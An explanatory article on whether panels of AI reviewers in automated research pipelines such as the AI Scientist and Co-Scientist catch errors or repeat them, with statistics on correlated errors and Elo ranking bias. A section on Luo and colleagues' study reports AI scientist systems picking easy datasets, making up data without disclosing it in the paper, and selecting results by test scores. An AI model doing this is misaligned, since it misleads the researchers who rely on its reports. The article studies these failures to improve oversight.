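# Do panels of AI reviewers catch errors in automated research, or share them?

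## Reviewer panels in automated research, and when agreement counts as evidence

In an automated research pipeline, AI agents propose ideas, run experiments, write up the results and then review the write-up. The reviewing is often done by several AI reviewers, which are language models, or agents built on them, that criticise or score a paper or hypothesis. Two or more reviewers form a reviewer panel when the pipeline combines their judgments. It is an open question whether such panels catch errors or whether their members make the same errors, so that a flawed result gets several approvals instead of one.

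The question matters because people read a shrinking share of research results as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that by its own measurement Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Human code review has become the bottleneck at the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

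### What a review stage passes on

Review stages come in three forms, which differ most in what they pass to the next stage. In the simplest, several reviewers read the same paper separately and the pipeline averages their scores. Some pipelines add a meta-review, a summary judgment that another model writes after reading the reviews, as an area chair does at a conference. The next stage mainly receives a number to compare with a threshold, so much of the information in the reviews is lost. On the ten-point scale that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, used in 2021, a 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. If two reviewers give a paper an 8 and a third gives it a 3 after finding a broken proof, the mean is 6.3 and the paper passes. The reviewer who finds the problem may not even give a low score. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how verdicts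 drift between model versions, cites a finding by Mao and colleagues that a language model can state serious weaknesses in a review and still score the paper above the threshold.

In critique and revision, the agent that wrote the paper uses the reviewers' comments to edit the draft before passing it on. If a reviewer points out that a claim lacks support, the agent can run the missing experiment or soften the claim. A later reader who sees only the new draft will struggle to tell which it did.

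In a pairwise tournament, an LLM judge (a large language model that scores or compares outputs) picks the better of two hypotheses at a time. The pipeline uses the results to compute Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which each win raises a rating, and raises it more when the beaten opponent was rated higher. The next stage receives only a relative ranking, so if all the hypotheses rest on the same wrong assumption, one of them still comes first.

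Automated research pipelines can use judges at more than one point. The first version of the AI Scientist, as shown in a diagram in the slides of NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), scores and archives ideas in one step and has a language model review the paper in another.

### Agreeing with each other, agreeing with people, being right

Agreement among reviewers is how often panel members give the same answer. Agreement with humans is how often they give the answer that human reviewers gave. Accuracy is how often the answer is right, which can be measured only where someone knows the right answer. These measures are easy to confuse. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) warn in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, "Consistency does not imply correctness." For example, two committees that both chose papers by counting the references would agree very well, but their agreement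 would not show that they had chosen the right papers.

Agreement between reviewers can mislead because it also rises when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of papers (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If they agree on 95% instead, and each is still right 90% of the time, the extra agreement can only come from overlapping mistakes. Both are then wrong on 7.5% of papers, so each shares three quarters of its errors with the other.

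How much agreement to expect also depends on the task. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark built on real scientific papers, used two panels of three LLM judges each. One panel had a list of flaws that the researchers had inserted into papers, and decided whether a review had detected each one. The correlations between its judges' votes ranged from 0.90 to 0.93. The other panel had no list and decided whether complaints about unaltered papers were real or spurious. Its correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. Reviewing a new result resembles the second task, so close agreement among AI reviewers on a new paper needs an explanation, such as an obvious flaw or a shared habit.

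Convergence means that reviewers' judgments are more alike than their accuracy explains. Reviewers who never see each other's work can independently make the same mistake because they trained on similar text, received the same instructions or lack the same information. Reviewers who start with different opinions can also come to agree after reading each other's views. A pipeline can prevent this second kind of convergence by collecting every verdict before showing any of them, and researchers can measure it by comparing verdicts from before and after reviewers read each other's views. Neither step helps against a mistake that all the reviewers made from the start. Catching that requires reviewers who differ in whatever caused the mistake, or another kind of check, such as rerunning the code.

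Human peer review may be developing some of the same problem. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) compares the individual claims in reviews at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and concludes that reviews of the same paper have become less independent of one another, in content as well as wording. One possible explanation is that reviewers who each consult a language model in private arrive at the same points without seeing one another's reviews. But the study does not establish that language models caused the change. Its samples also switch in 2026 from final reviews to reviews taken during the discussion phase, so 2026 to 2027 is the only step that compares reviews from the same stage.

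### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Suppose n reviewers score a paper, and each score is the paper's true merit plus an error. Every error has variance s², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n−1) covariances of rs², which gives

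variance of the mean = s²(1 + (n−1)r) / n

With r = 0 this is s²/n, the usual gain from averaging. Set the general expression equal to s²/m, solve for m, and the result is the number of reviewers with unrelated errors who would give the same precision as the actual panel:

effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to panels of LLM judges and credits it to Kish (1965).

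To take two illustrative values of r, eight reviewers count as about 4.7 independent reviewers at r = 0.1 and about 2.6 at r = 0.3. Doubling the panel to sixteen raises the second figure only to 2.9. The formula approaches 1/r as n grows, so at r = 0.3 no panel can count as more than about 3.3. Real panels can do worse than this. Kohli found that nine judges counted as about 2.2.

The formula accounts for the spread of reviewers' errors but not their average. If every reviewer scores every paper a point too high, the panel's mean is also a point too high, and r does not reflect this. This is a realistic worry, since raw scores from language models are lenient and bunched together, according to work cited in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. The formula also assumes that r is the same for every pair of reviewers. That seems to matter less, since Kohli got almost the same answer using a second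 method without this assumption.

The effective number does not predict how often a majority vote is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) use the same formula in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and give this warning. In their results on one set of 400 comparisons, three leading models from different companies had an effective number of only 1.4, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed bank of eleven judges, which included weaker models, had an effective number of 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time. Reviewers that tend to make the same errors can still be right more often than a more varied panel if they make few enough errors, but their agreement adds little confidence beyond what one of them already gave.

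For catching flaws, the relevant measure is how often all the reviewers miss the same flaw, not the average. In a second example, again with invented numbers, each of three reviewers misses 40% of the flaws in the papers it reads. If the misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. Now suppose that no reviewer can detect 20% of the flaws, and that each independently misses 25% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 40% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25), so testing reviewers individually would not distinguish the two cases. But all three now miss about 21% of the flaws (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25³), more than three times as many.

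Larger panels widen the gap. The last column of the table below shows a third invented case, in which every flaw can be caught but some are harder to see than others. Each flaw's chance of being missed is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 2/3 and 1, which varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and the average chance is again 40%.

| Reviewers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if 20% of flaws are invisible | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
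|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% | 6% |

In both of the cases with shared misses, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.375. Panels of three let through similar numbers of flaws in the two cases, but with ten reviewers, one panel lets through three times as many as the other. So even a well-measured correlation is not enough to predict what a bigger panel would catch, and a tester has to look at which flaws the reviewers miss together.

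A paper can realistically have flaws that none of its reviewers can see. The slides of the NeurIPS session include work by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah in which two open-source AI scientist systems made up their own datasets and reported the results as if they came from the original ones. A human or AI reviewer who gets only the finished paper has little chance of noticing this. Shah recommended requiring the logs and the generated code along with the paper.

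### The human baseline

Judging AI panels requires knowing how well human reviewers do on the same measure, including how much they agree with each other. The best-known figures come from two experiments at NeurIPS. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the programme, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about acceptance on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 203 of them, or 23.0%. In both years, each committee turned down about half of what the other had accepted: 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021.

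Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate of 22.7%, would disagree on 35.1% of papers, which is more than the actual committees did, but not enormously more. *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates review noise at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, checked its simulation against both experiments. With three reviewers per committee, the simulation matched the disagreement observed in 2021.

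Not all of this disagreement is error. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs of the disputed papers what had happened, and 48% of the responses described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee had found a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The chairs accepted a disputed paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected four papers under that exception. This rule let one good criticism outweigh a whole committee's approval, which averaging does not allow.

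On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so even a unanimous decision did not guarantee that a second committee would agree. Discussion also did little to bring the committees closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. Discussion that moved reviewers towards a common truth about the papers would probably have raised the correlation more.

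The selection of the very top papers was the least reproducible. If the conference had accepted only the papers marked for talks and spotlights, the two committees would have picked 29 and 25 papers, with 3 in common. A research pipeline that keeps only its few highest-ranked ideas makes the same sort of selection. Its ranking may be more repeatable than a human one, since it can use the same judge every time, but that would not make the ranking more accurate.

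### Why matching human verdicts is a weak test

Researchers often evaluate AI reviewers by how well they predict human scores or acceptance decisions. Those human judgments are so noisy that a good match proves little. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of the papers they both reviewed. A program that rejected every paper would have agreed with either committee about as often, because the committees accepted only 22.7%. There are better measures than raw agreement, but one can improve while another barely changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which adding an area chair's guidance to the prompt cut the average distance from human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but raised the rank correlation with those scores only from 0.377 to 0.387. The model's scores moved to the part of the scale that people use, but its ranking of the papers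 came almost no closer to theirs.

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into a part common to all the paper's reviewers, an offset for how harshly the reviewer marks, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's opinion of the paper. With the offset removed, the common part and the remainder were about equal. They call the common part objective quality, but their model identifies it only as what the reviewers share. If a panel of AI reviewers had a shared blind spot, the same analysis would count it as quality.

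They did use citations as an outside check. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers. Citations are a crude measure of merit, as they acknowledge, but the result suggests that human verdicts are more useful as a benchmark for spotting weak papers than for ranking good ones.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to verdict matching in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Two reviewers can make the same recommendation but identify entirely different problems, so matching verdicts don't show whether the criticisms are correct, important or supported by the evidence. For a pipeline that revises its papers in response to criticism, these qualities matter more than the verdict.

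Human reviews are also becoming a less reliable standard for judging AI reviewers. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) used human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024 because later reviewers may well have had help from language models. But those older papers and reviews have been public for years and are probably in the models' training data, so a model that appears to predict an old verdict may have memorized it.

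Comparing AI reviewers with human committees is still useful, because human committees beat chance and an AI reviewer whose verdicts bore no relation to theirs would be hard to trust. But an AI reviewer can pass this test and still miss most of the errors.

### Biases that a vote may not remove

LLM judges are prone to some systematic errors. Position bias means preferring a text because of where it appears in the prompt, such as first of two. Length bias means rating longer text higher even when the extra length adds nothing. Self-preference means favouring text that the judge or a similar model wrote.

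Voting cancels such a bias only if panel members are biased in different directions. If all of them favour longer papers, a panel of ten will too. Human ratings are not a reliable check on length bias either. In a randomised trial that Shah presented at the NeurIPS session, people's average rating of peer reviews rose from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale when researchers padded the reviews without adding useful information.

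Position bias is the easiest to deal with, since a tester can randomise the order of the two texts, as Hossain and colleagues did, or run each comparison in both orders. A tester can check for length bias by padding a text. Self-preference is harder to identify because a judge may favour its own model's text simply because that text is better, so the tester needs an independent measure of quality to distinguish the two.

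## The AI Scientist: several reviews from one model

The AI Scientist is an automated pipeline for machine learning research, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built it with university researchers. Its review stage is about as uniform as a panel can be, because one model reviews the finished paper five times under the same instructions and then summarizes the reviews.

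*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version of the system, which starts from a small working program that a person supplies. A language model proposes changes to the program, runs experiments and writes a paper, for about $15. A second version, from 2025, writes its own starting code and explores variants of each experiment in a branching search. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, gives the current account of both versions and describes a newer reviewer.

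Other models judge and filter the work before it reaches the reviewer, which comes last in the pipeline. In the second version, GPT-4o picks which experiment to develop further, a vision-language model looks for faults in the plots, and another LLM judge selects the most promising result from each stage to continue from.

Its reviews can also guide the next round of ideas, but the 2024 team generated ideas without waiting for reviews, to save time, and saw no drop in quality "as measured by the average review score". The reviewer has mattered more as a way to measure quality. The 2026 paper claims that newer models and more computing power produce better papers, and it bases both claims on the reviewer's scores. If the reviewer consistently scores papers higher for something other than merit, such as polish, part of the improvement could be in polish.

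### From review form to verdict

The 2024 reviewer was GPT-4o. It received the paper's text, the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and one example review, and filled in a form with strengths, weaknesses, a preliminary decision, and scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, overall quality and its own confidence. It then reread and revised its review in five rounds of self-reflection. The pipeline collected five such reviews, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. It then prompted the model to write a meta-review in the role of an area chair. A paper passed if it scored at least 6, a "weak accept", which was roughly the average score of accepted papers.

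The 2026 reviewer uses a newer OpenAI model, o4-mini, and keeps the review form, the five reviews, and the meta-review. The model acting as area chair reads all five reviews and makes the decision. The paper's main text describes neither self-reflection nor a score threshold for this version.

Lu and colleagues describe the area chair's task as finding consensus among the reviews. This could be a weakness in an error check because, as with averaging, four favourable reviews can outweigh a fifth that found a real flaw. An area chair meant to catch errors would investigate the one objection.

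### How well it matches conference decisions

Sakana AI says the current reviewer "matches human performance". The evidence is a comparison with past decisions at ICLR, which publishes rejections as well as acceptances. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of ICLR's accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of its rejected papers that the reviewer rejects. Guessing at random and rejecting every paper both score 50%.

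The human figure comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, and measures how well one committee's decisions matched the other's.

| Reviewer and papers | Balanced accuracy | Accepts papers the conference rejected | Rejects papers the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o reviewer of 2024, ICLR 2022 | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| Current reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
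| Current reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The two rows for the current reviewer are a check for memorisation. The 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 could have been in o4-mini's training data, along with the decisions on them, but the 2025 papers came out too late. Balanced accuracy was three points lower on the 2025 papers, and Lu and colleagues conclude that memorisation had at most a minimal effect. That seems fair, given margins of error of three to four points, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

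The last two columns matter more. On the 2025 papers, the AI reviewer and the human committee had the same balanced accuracy but made opposite errors. Judged against the other committee's decisions, the human committee wrongly rejected about half of the good papers and let through 17% of the bad ones. The AI reviewer let through 52% of the bad ones. Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but at a stage meant to stop flawed work, the AI reviewer's errors are much worse.

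The share of bad papers also matters. The conference accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 set. At the error rates in the table, the reviewer would accept about 66% of the set, and 44% of its acceptances would be papers the conference had rejected. If only one paper in ten from a pipeline deserved acceptance, about 85% of the reviewer's acceptances would be mistakes at the same error rates. Error rates on AI-written papers may differ from those on human ones, but a pipeline that produces mostly weak papers needs a reviewer that rarely accepts them.

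Sakana AI also points to its reviewer's F1 score, which was 0.67 on the 2025 papers, against 0.49 for the human committees. F1 combines the share of acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers accepted, and it tends to rise when a larger share of the papers are good. A program that accepted every paper in the 2025 set would score 0.61, which also beats the human figure. The human committees chose from a pool with a much lower acceptance rate, so the two F1 scores are not comparable. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the pools differ and that the comparison is inexact.

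The 2024 paper also compares the AI reviewer with humans in a way that favors the AI. The AI reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two individual human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14. But an average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so any score that tracks a paper's merit will correlate better with the average. If every pair of humans has a correlation of 0.14, one more human should have a correlation of about 0.21 with the average of three others. The AI reviewer did slightly worse than that.

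In the 2024 tests, self-reflection and the example review each raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Combining five reviews and adding a meta-review did not substantially improve performance, though Lu and colleagues say that it can reduce variance. One would expect so little improvement if the reviewer repeats most of its mistakes from run to run.

### What repeated reviews average out

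Suppose a model's score for a paper is the paper's true merit plus two errors. One is fixed: the model makes it every time it reads that paper, perhaps because it does not understand the method. The other is random and changes with each run. If the fixed errors have variance f² across papers and the random errors have variance e², then

error variance of the average of n runs = f² + e²/n

Averaging more runs shrinks only the second term. The correlation between the errors of two runs is f²/(f² + e²), which goes into the formula for the effective number of reviewers. With invented values of f = 1 point and e = 0.5 points, the correlation is 0.8. Five reviews then count as about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of reviews can count as more than 1.25. As in any panel, averaging also leaves general leniency or harshness unchanged.

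The random part is easy to measure by running the same review again. According to a news article by Voss (2026), *56.5% Score Drift*, Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland did this in October 2026 with 200 ICLR papers and ten runs per paper. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. For two other OpenAI models, the figure was a little over 30%.

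Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, though Voss treats these figures as a serious failure. If all papers were equally prone to drift, a 56.5% rate of identical scores would mean that a single run departs from a paper's usual score only about 6% of the time. Scores for at least 91.5% of papers also stayed within one point across all ten runs. A one-point difference can still flip the decision on a borderline paper, so averaging several runs is a reasonable remedy. But the narrow spread limits what averaging can achieve, since a model that rates a bad paper 7 or 8 every time will still give it an average between 7 and 8.

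In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 230 papers five times each from their abstracts. The researchers averaged one to five of the runs and compared the resulting accept-or-reject verdicts with the reference decisions. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when perfect), stayed between 0.046 and 0.052 however many runs they averaged. The extra runs made the scores steadier but did not move them across the acceptance threshold.

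Averaging helps rankings more, though not much. On a larger set of 11,513 papers, the rankings from two runs had a correlation of only 0.363, so there was much noise to remove. The average of three runs had a correlation of 0.204 with the reference ranking. A rough calculation from these two figures suggests that even an unlimited number of runs would raise that correlation only to about 0.26. The model was small and old, and it read only abstracts. A current model reading whole papers should do better, but the limit on averaging has the same cause.

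AI reviewers can be consistent because they give most papers similar verdicts. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. Jev, one of the two most consistent, changed its rating between two reviews of a paper only about 5% of the time, and it rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or better. Harsh reviewers can be consistent for the same reason. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, against 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark uses Astra as its default judge partly because of this consistency. But Astra let no submission past the first two of the benchmark's criteria, so its perfect agreement with itself on later decisions was partly the result of repeated rejections.

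Some systematic errors are fixable. In the 2024 tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Lu and colleagues then replaced Sonnet's decisions with a rule that accepted only papers it had scored 8 or higher, which raised its balanced accuracy from 52% to 59%. A strict threshold corrects for a model that scores every paper too high, if the tester has known decisions to calibrate against. The threshold does not help when a model overrates one paper because it missed a flaw, and five more reviews from the same model probably won't help either.

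### What people found in the papers

The 2024 paper closely examines one AI-written paper, on a method for generating sets of points that form simple two-dimensional shapes, so the reviewer's complaints can be compared with the actual flaws. The team found a design error in the network, where a step meant to enlarge the input had no real effect. The AI-written paper also reported the wrong hardware and claimed a "3.3% improvement" where the result had become slightly worse, with an error measure rising from 0.090 to 0.093.

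In its full five-review form, the reviewer gave the paper a 5 and rejected it. It listed as weaknesses a lack of theory, high computing cost, unclear passages, simple datasets and too few supporting experiments, complaints that would fit many machine-learning papers. Lu and colleagues say it only partly caught the real shortcomings, by asking for more detail on the enlarging step. It did not list the false "improvement" as a weakness, although the numbers were in the paper. The verdict was defensible, but a revision based on the review could have left the main errors in place. This is one example from a 2024 model, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

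In 2025 the team submitted three papers generated by the second version of the system to an ICLR workshop on negative results in deep learning. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell below the threshold. According to slides from the NeurIPS session, one received scores of 3, 4 and 7, and the other received three 3s. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned before submitting.

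This was a real achievement, but it provides little evidence about how well the automated reviewer works. People filtered the system's output at each stage and chose the three papers, partly by checking that the code correctly implemented the idea. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's own researchers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Lu and colleagues list the system's common failures as underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, weak methods, duplicated figures and invented details such as inaccurate citations.

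The human reviewers disagreed widely on the paper they scored 3, 4 and 7. Some of that gap is surely noise, but an area chair would also learn from it that one reviewer had seen something the others had not, and that the paper needed another look. In the Auckland study, repeated scores from one model rarely differed by more than a point, so a same-model panel will seldom give this kind of warning, even on papers where it is wrong.

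Outside researchers have also found more basic problems. Beel and colleagues (2025) found that 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors, according to *AI Scientist v2*, a summary on a teaching website. These failures are wasteful but comparatively safe, because a program that crashes produces an error message, and the pipeline can try again or abandon the experiment. If an experiment runs smoothly but measures the wrong thing, it goes into the paper, and the reviewers have to catch the error.

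### What the write-up leaves out

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for faults of this second kind in the AI Scientist's second version and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system. They invented a task that could not have been in the models' training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", determines whether the row is valid. Because they controlled the data, they knew what honest research on it should look like.

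In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets for testing its method. The datasets spanned five levels of difficulty and were listed in random order under random names. When the AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level. When it couldn't, 18% did. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. A paper that reports good results on four datasets looks the same whether the system chose them because they were representative, easy or first on the list.

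Another experiment tested whether the systems cheated by using the test data. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would be expected to score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test answers, but they found no sign of that. However, in five of the AI Scientist's runs, the system used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished paper sometimes did not mention it. In one case, Agent Laboratory's logs included the reason for making up data, which was to speed up training or prototyping, but the paper did not. A reviewer with access to the pipeline's own records could have found the problem there.

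The most damaging fault was in how the systems choose which results to report. Luo and colleagues took five candidate projects, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only their test scores, so that the project with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both systems tended to select projects by their test scores, which inflates the reported result. Suppose a system tries 20 variants that are all equally good, and chance moves each test score by about one point (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will look almost 1.9 points better than average. If the paper reports only that variant, its reviewers can't tell that the system tried 19 others.

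Luo and colleagues then measured how well an AI auditor could detect the faults they had studied. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

More reviewers would be a poor substitute for that evidence. Suppose five auditors each have a 51% chance of being right and their errors are independent, which is the best case for voting. Their majority would be right about 52% of the time. It would take a vote of about a thousand such auditors to match the single auditor who had logs and code. Real auditors who all read the same paper would do worse, since they would all lack any fact the paper leaves out. Using different models does not solve this, because even a perfect reader cannot report an experiment that the paper never mentions.

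The AI Scientist's reviewer is in this position because it receives only the PDF. Earlier in the 2026 pipeline, OpenAI's o3 critiques the code after each run, which may catch some wrong implementations. But a critic that looks at one experiment at a time can't easily tell that the system ran many and reported the best. That requires the record of the whole project, which the pipeline already keeps. Even with such records, the auditor in Luo and colleagues' tests was wrong roughly a quarter of the time.

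## Co-Scientist: ranking hypotheses by tournament

A scientist describes a research goal to Google's Co-Scientist in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. It ranks the hypotheses before anyone has run an experiment, so its judges, unlike reviewers of a finished paper, have no results to check. They have only the text of each proposal and whatever they can find in the literature. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* and test it mainly in biomedicine.

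Every agent in the Co-Scientist study ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 models, apart from some component tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. As with the AI Scientist's five reviews, this is close to one model in several roles. If Gemini is wrong about a protein, the error can enter the hypothesis, go unnoticed in review and help the hypothesis win its match.

### From proposal to ranking

Co-Scientist uses six kinds of agent, and a supervisor agent decides which to run next. The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It reads papers it finds by web search, simulates debates among experts, and looks for chains of testable assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.

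The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first discards obviously weak or unoriginal hypotheses in a quick review without web search, then reviews the rest with a full literature search. In a deeper check, it splits a hypothesis into its assumptions, evaluates each separately, and decides whether a wrong assumption invalidates the hypothesis or can be fixed. It can also simulate a proposed mechanism step by step to look for ways the mechanism could fail.

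Searching the literature greatly improves the agent's judgments of novelty. Gottweis and colleagues built a benchmark from 200 recent biology papers and had the agent rate the novelty of ideas from it that were already published. The average score was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Adding reviewers without search would not have supplied the missing literature.

The Ranking agent then runs the tournament. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, which it identifies using a similarity map from the Proximity agent. It also gives priority to new and top-ranked hypotheses. To compare two top-ranked hypotheses, the model simulates a scientific debate over several turns before picking a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single comparison, which saves computing time.

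The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It combines them, simplifies them, fills gaps in their reasoning or deliberately tries something different. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision does harm only if the judge prefers it.

Finally, the Meta-review agent summarizes the points that recur in reviews and match debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round. In one illustration, 90% of the reviews mention that a proposed drug may not cross from the blood into the brain. After the meta-review, all reviews cover this. That's useful when the objection is right, but a mistaken objection would spread to every reviewer in the same way. The Generation agent can also learn from the summary what tends to win. Later hypotheses could therefore get better at winning matches without becoming more likely to be true.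 Gottweis and colleagues say the Generation agent uses the feedback selectively, to avoid fitting its hypotheses too closely to the critiques.

### Elo ratings and a biased judge

Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. Under the standard Elo formula, if hypotheses A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each match, both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected score. They stop drifting once the expected scores match how often the judge picks each hypothesis. The ratings therefore summarize the judge's choices and are only as accurate as those choices.

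Suppose two hypotheses are equally sound, but one is more fluently written and the judge picks it 60% of the time. Their ratings settle at the gap d for which the expected score is 0.6:

10^(d/400) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so d = 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points

Playing more matches doesn't correct this. If someone calculates the ratings from all the matches at once, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 139 points after 25 matches, 70 after 100 and 17 after 1,600. A careful reader who thought the gap could be chance after 25 matches would be wrongly confident after 1,600 that the fluent hypothesis was better.

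The bias can also hide a real difference in soundness. If the plainer hypothesis would win 60% of matches on soundness alone, the bias roughly cancels that advantage and the two hypotheses tie.

Picking one winner from a large pool makes the problem worse. Suppose merit and fluency are unrelated, both follow bell curves, and they contribute equally to the spread of ratings. If the leader is rated 300 points above average, then on average only 150 of those points come from merit.

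Co-Scientist may add to the problem by matching similar hypotheses against each other. Gottweis and colleagues found that similar hypotheses usually had similar quality scores. Matching them is a sensible way to rank close rivals, but a small bias is most likely to decide a match when the two hypotheses differ little in actual quality.

Across 2,000 pairs of ideas, Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever idea came second in a simple comparison, and the debate format almost eliminated this bias. But swapping the order of the ideas can't reveal a preference for fluent writing, because a text is equally fluent in either position.

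### Whether higher-rated hypotheses are better

The best evidence for the ranking comes from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Co-Scientist treated each question as a research goal, produced many answers and ranked them. Higher-rated answers were right more often, both across all questions and within each one. Co-Scientist's top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues also had plain Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times, to account for some questions being easier than others.

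This is a real test of the ranking, and it shows that the judge's preferences carry information about which answers are correct. Still, the top-ranked answer was wrong on more than one in five questions, and experts already knew the answers to these questions.

The benchmark of 200 biology papers, in which the system must rediscover a paper's hypothesis without access to the paper, is closer to research. On 600 ideas from this task, the Reflection agent's ordinary review scores had an AUC of 0.521. AUC is the chance that a correct idea gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Guidance from the Meta-review agent raised it to 0.597. These figures are based on review scores, not Elo ratings, but they suggest that the system finds research ideas harder to judge than exam answers, where the comparable figures were 0.629 and 0.634.

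In an analysis of 150 GPQA questions, an answer revised by the Evolution agent won the tournament on 134. On those 134, the best revised answer was right 75.4% of the time and the best original answer 70.9%, a difference of about six questions. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the revised answers may have been hardly more accurate. They could have won so often because the system produced many more of them than original answers, or because the judge favoured polish.

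Gottweis and colleagues also report that Elo ratings kept rising as the system ran longer, across 203 research goals. They note that these ratings are the system's own evaluation, not independent ground truth. A rising rating shows that the judge ranks the later hypotheses above the earlier ones, which could reflect better science, better writing or both.

The expert ratings are weak support. Experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 research goals, and Co-Scientist's average position was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would average 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 for 11 goals, so Co-Scientist's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The experts gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Four LLM judges also placed it first on average over 15 goals, though two of them were Gemini models. All of these results compare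 whole systems, so they don't show whether the hypothesis ranked first within a tournament is better than the one ranked twentieth. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

The following table separates the tests of the ranking from the rest.

| Evidence | Sample | Result | Does it test the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against accuracy on GPQA | 150 questions in a related analysis; no number given for this one | Higher-rated answers more often right | Yes, on exam questions |
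| Experts compare four systems | 11 research goals | Average position 2.36 out of 4 | No, it compares systems |
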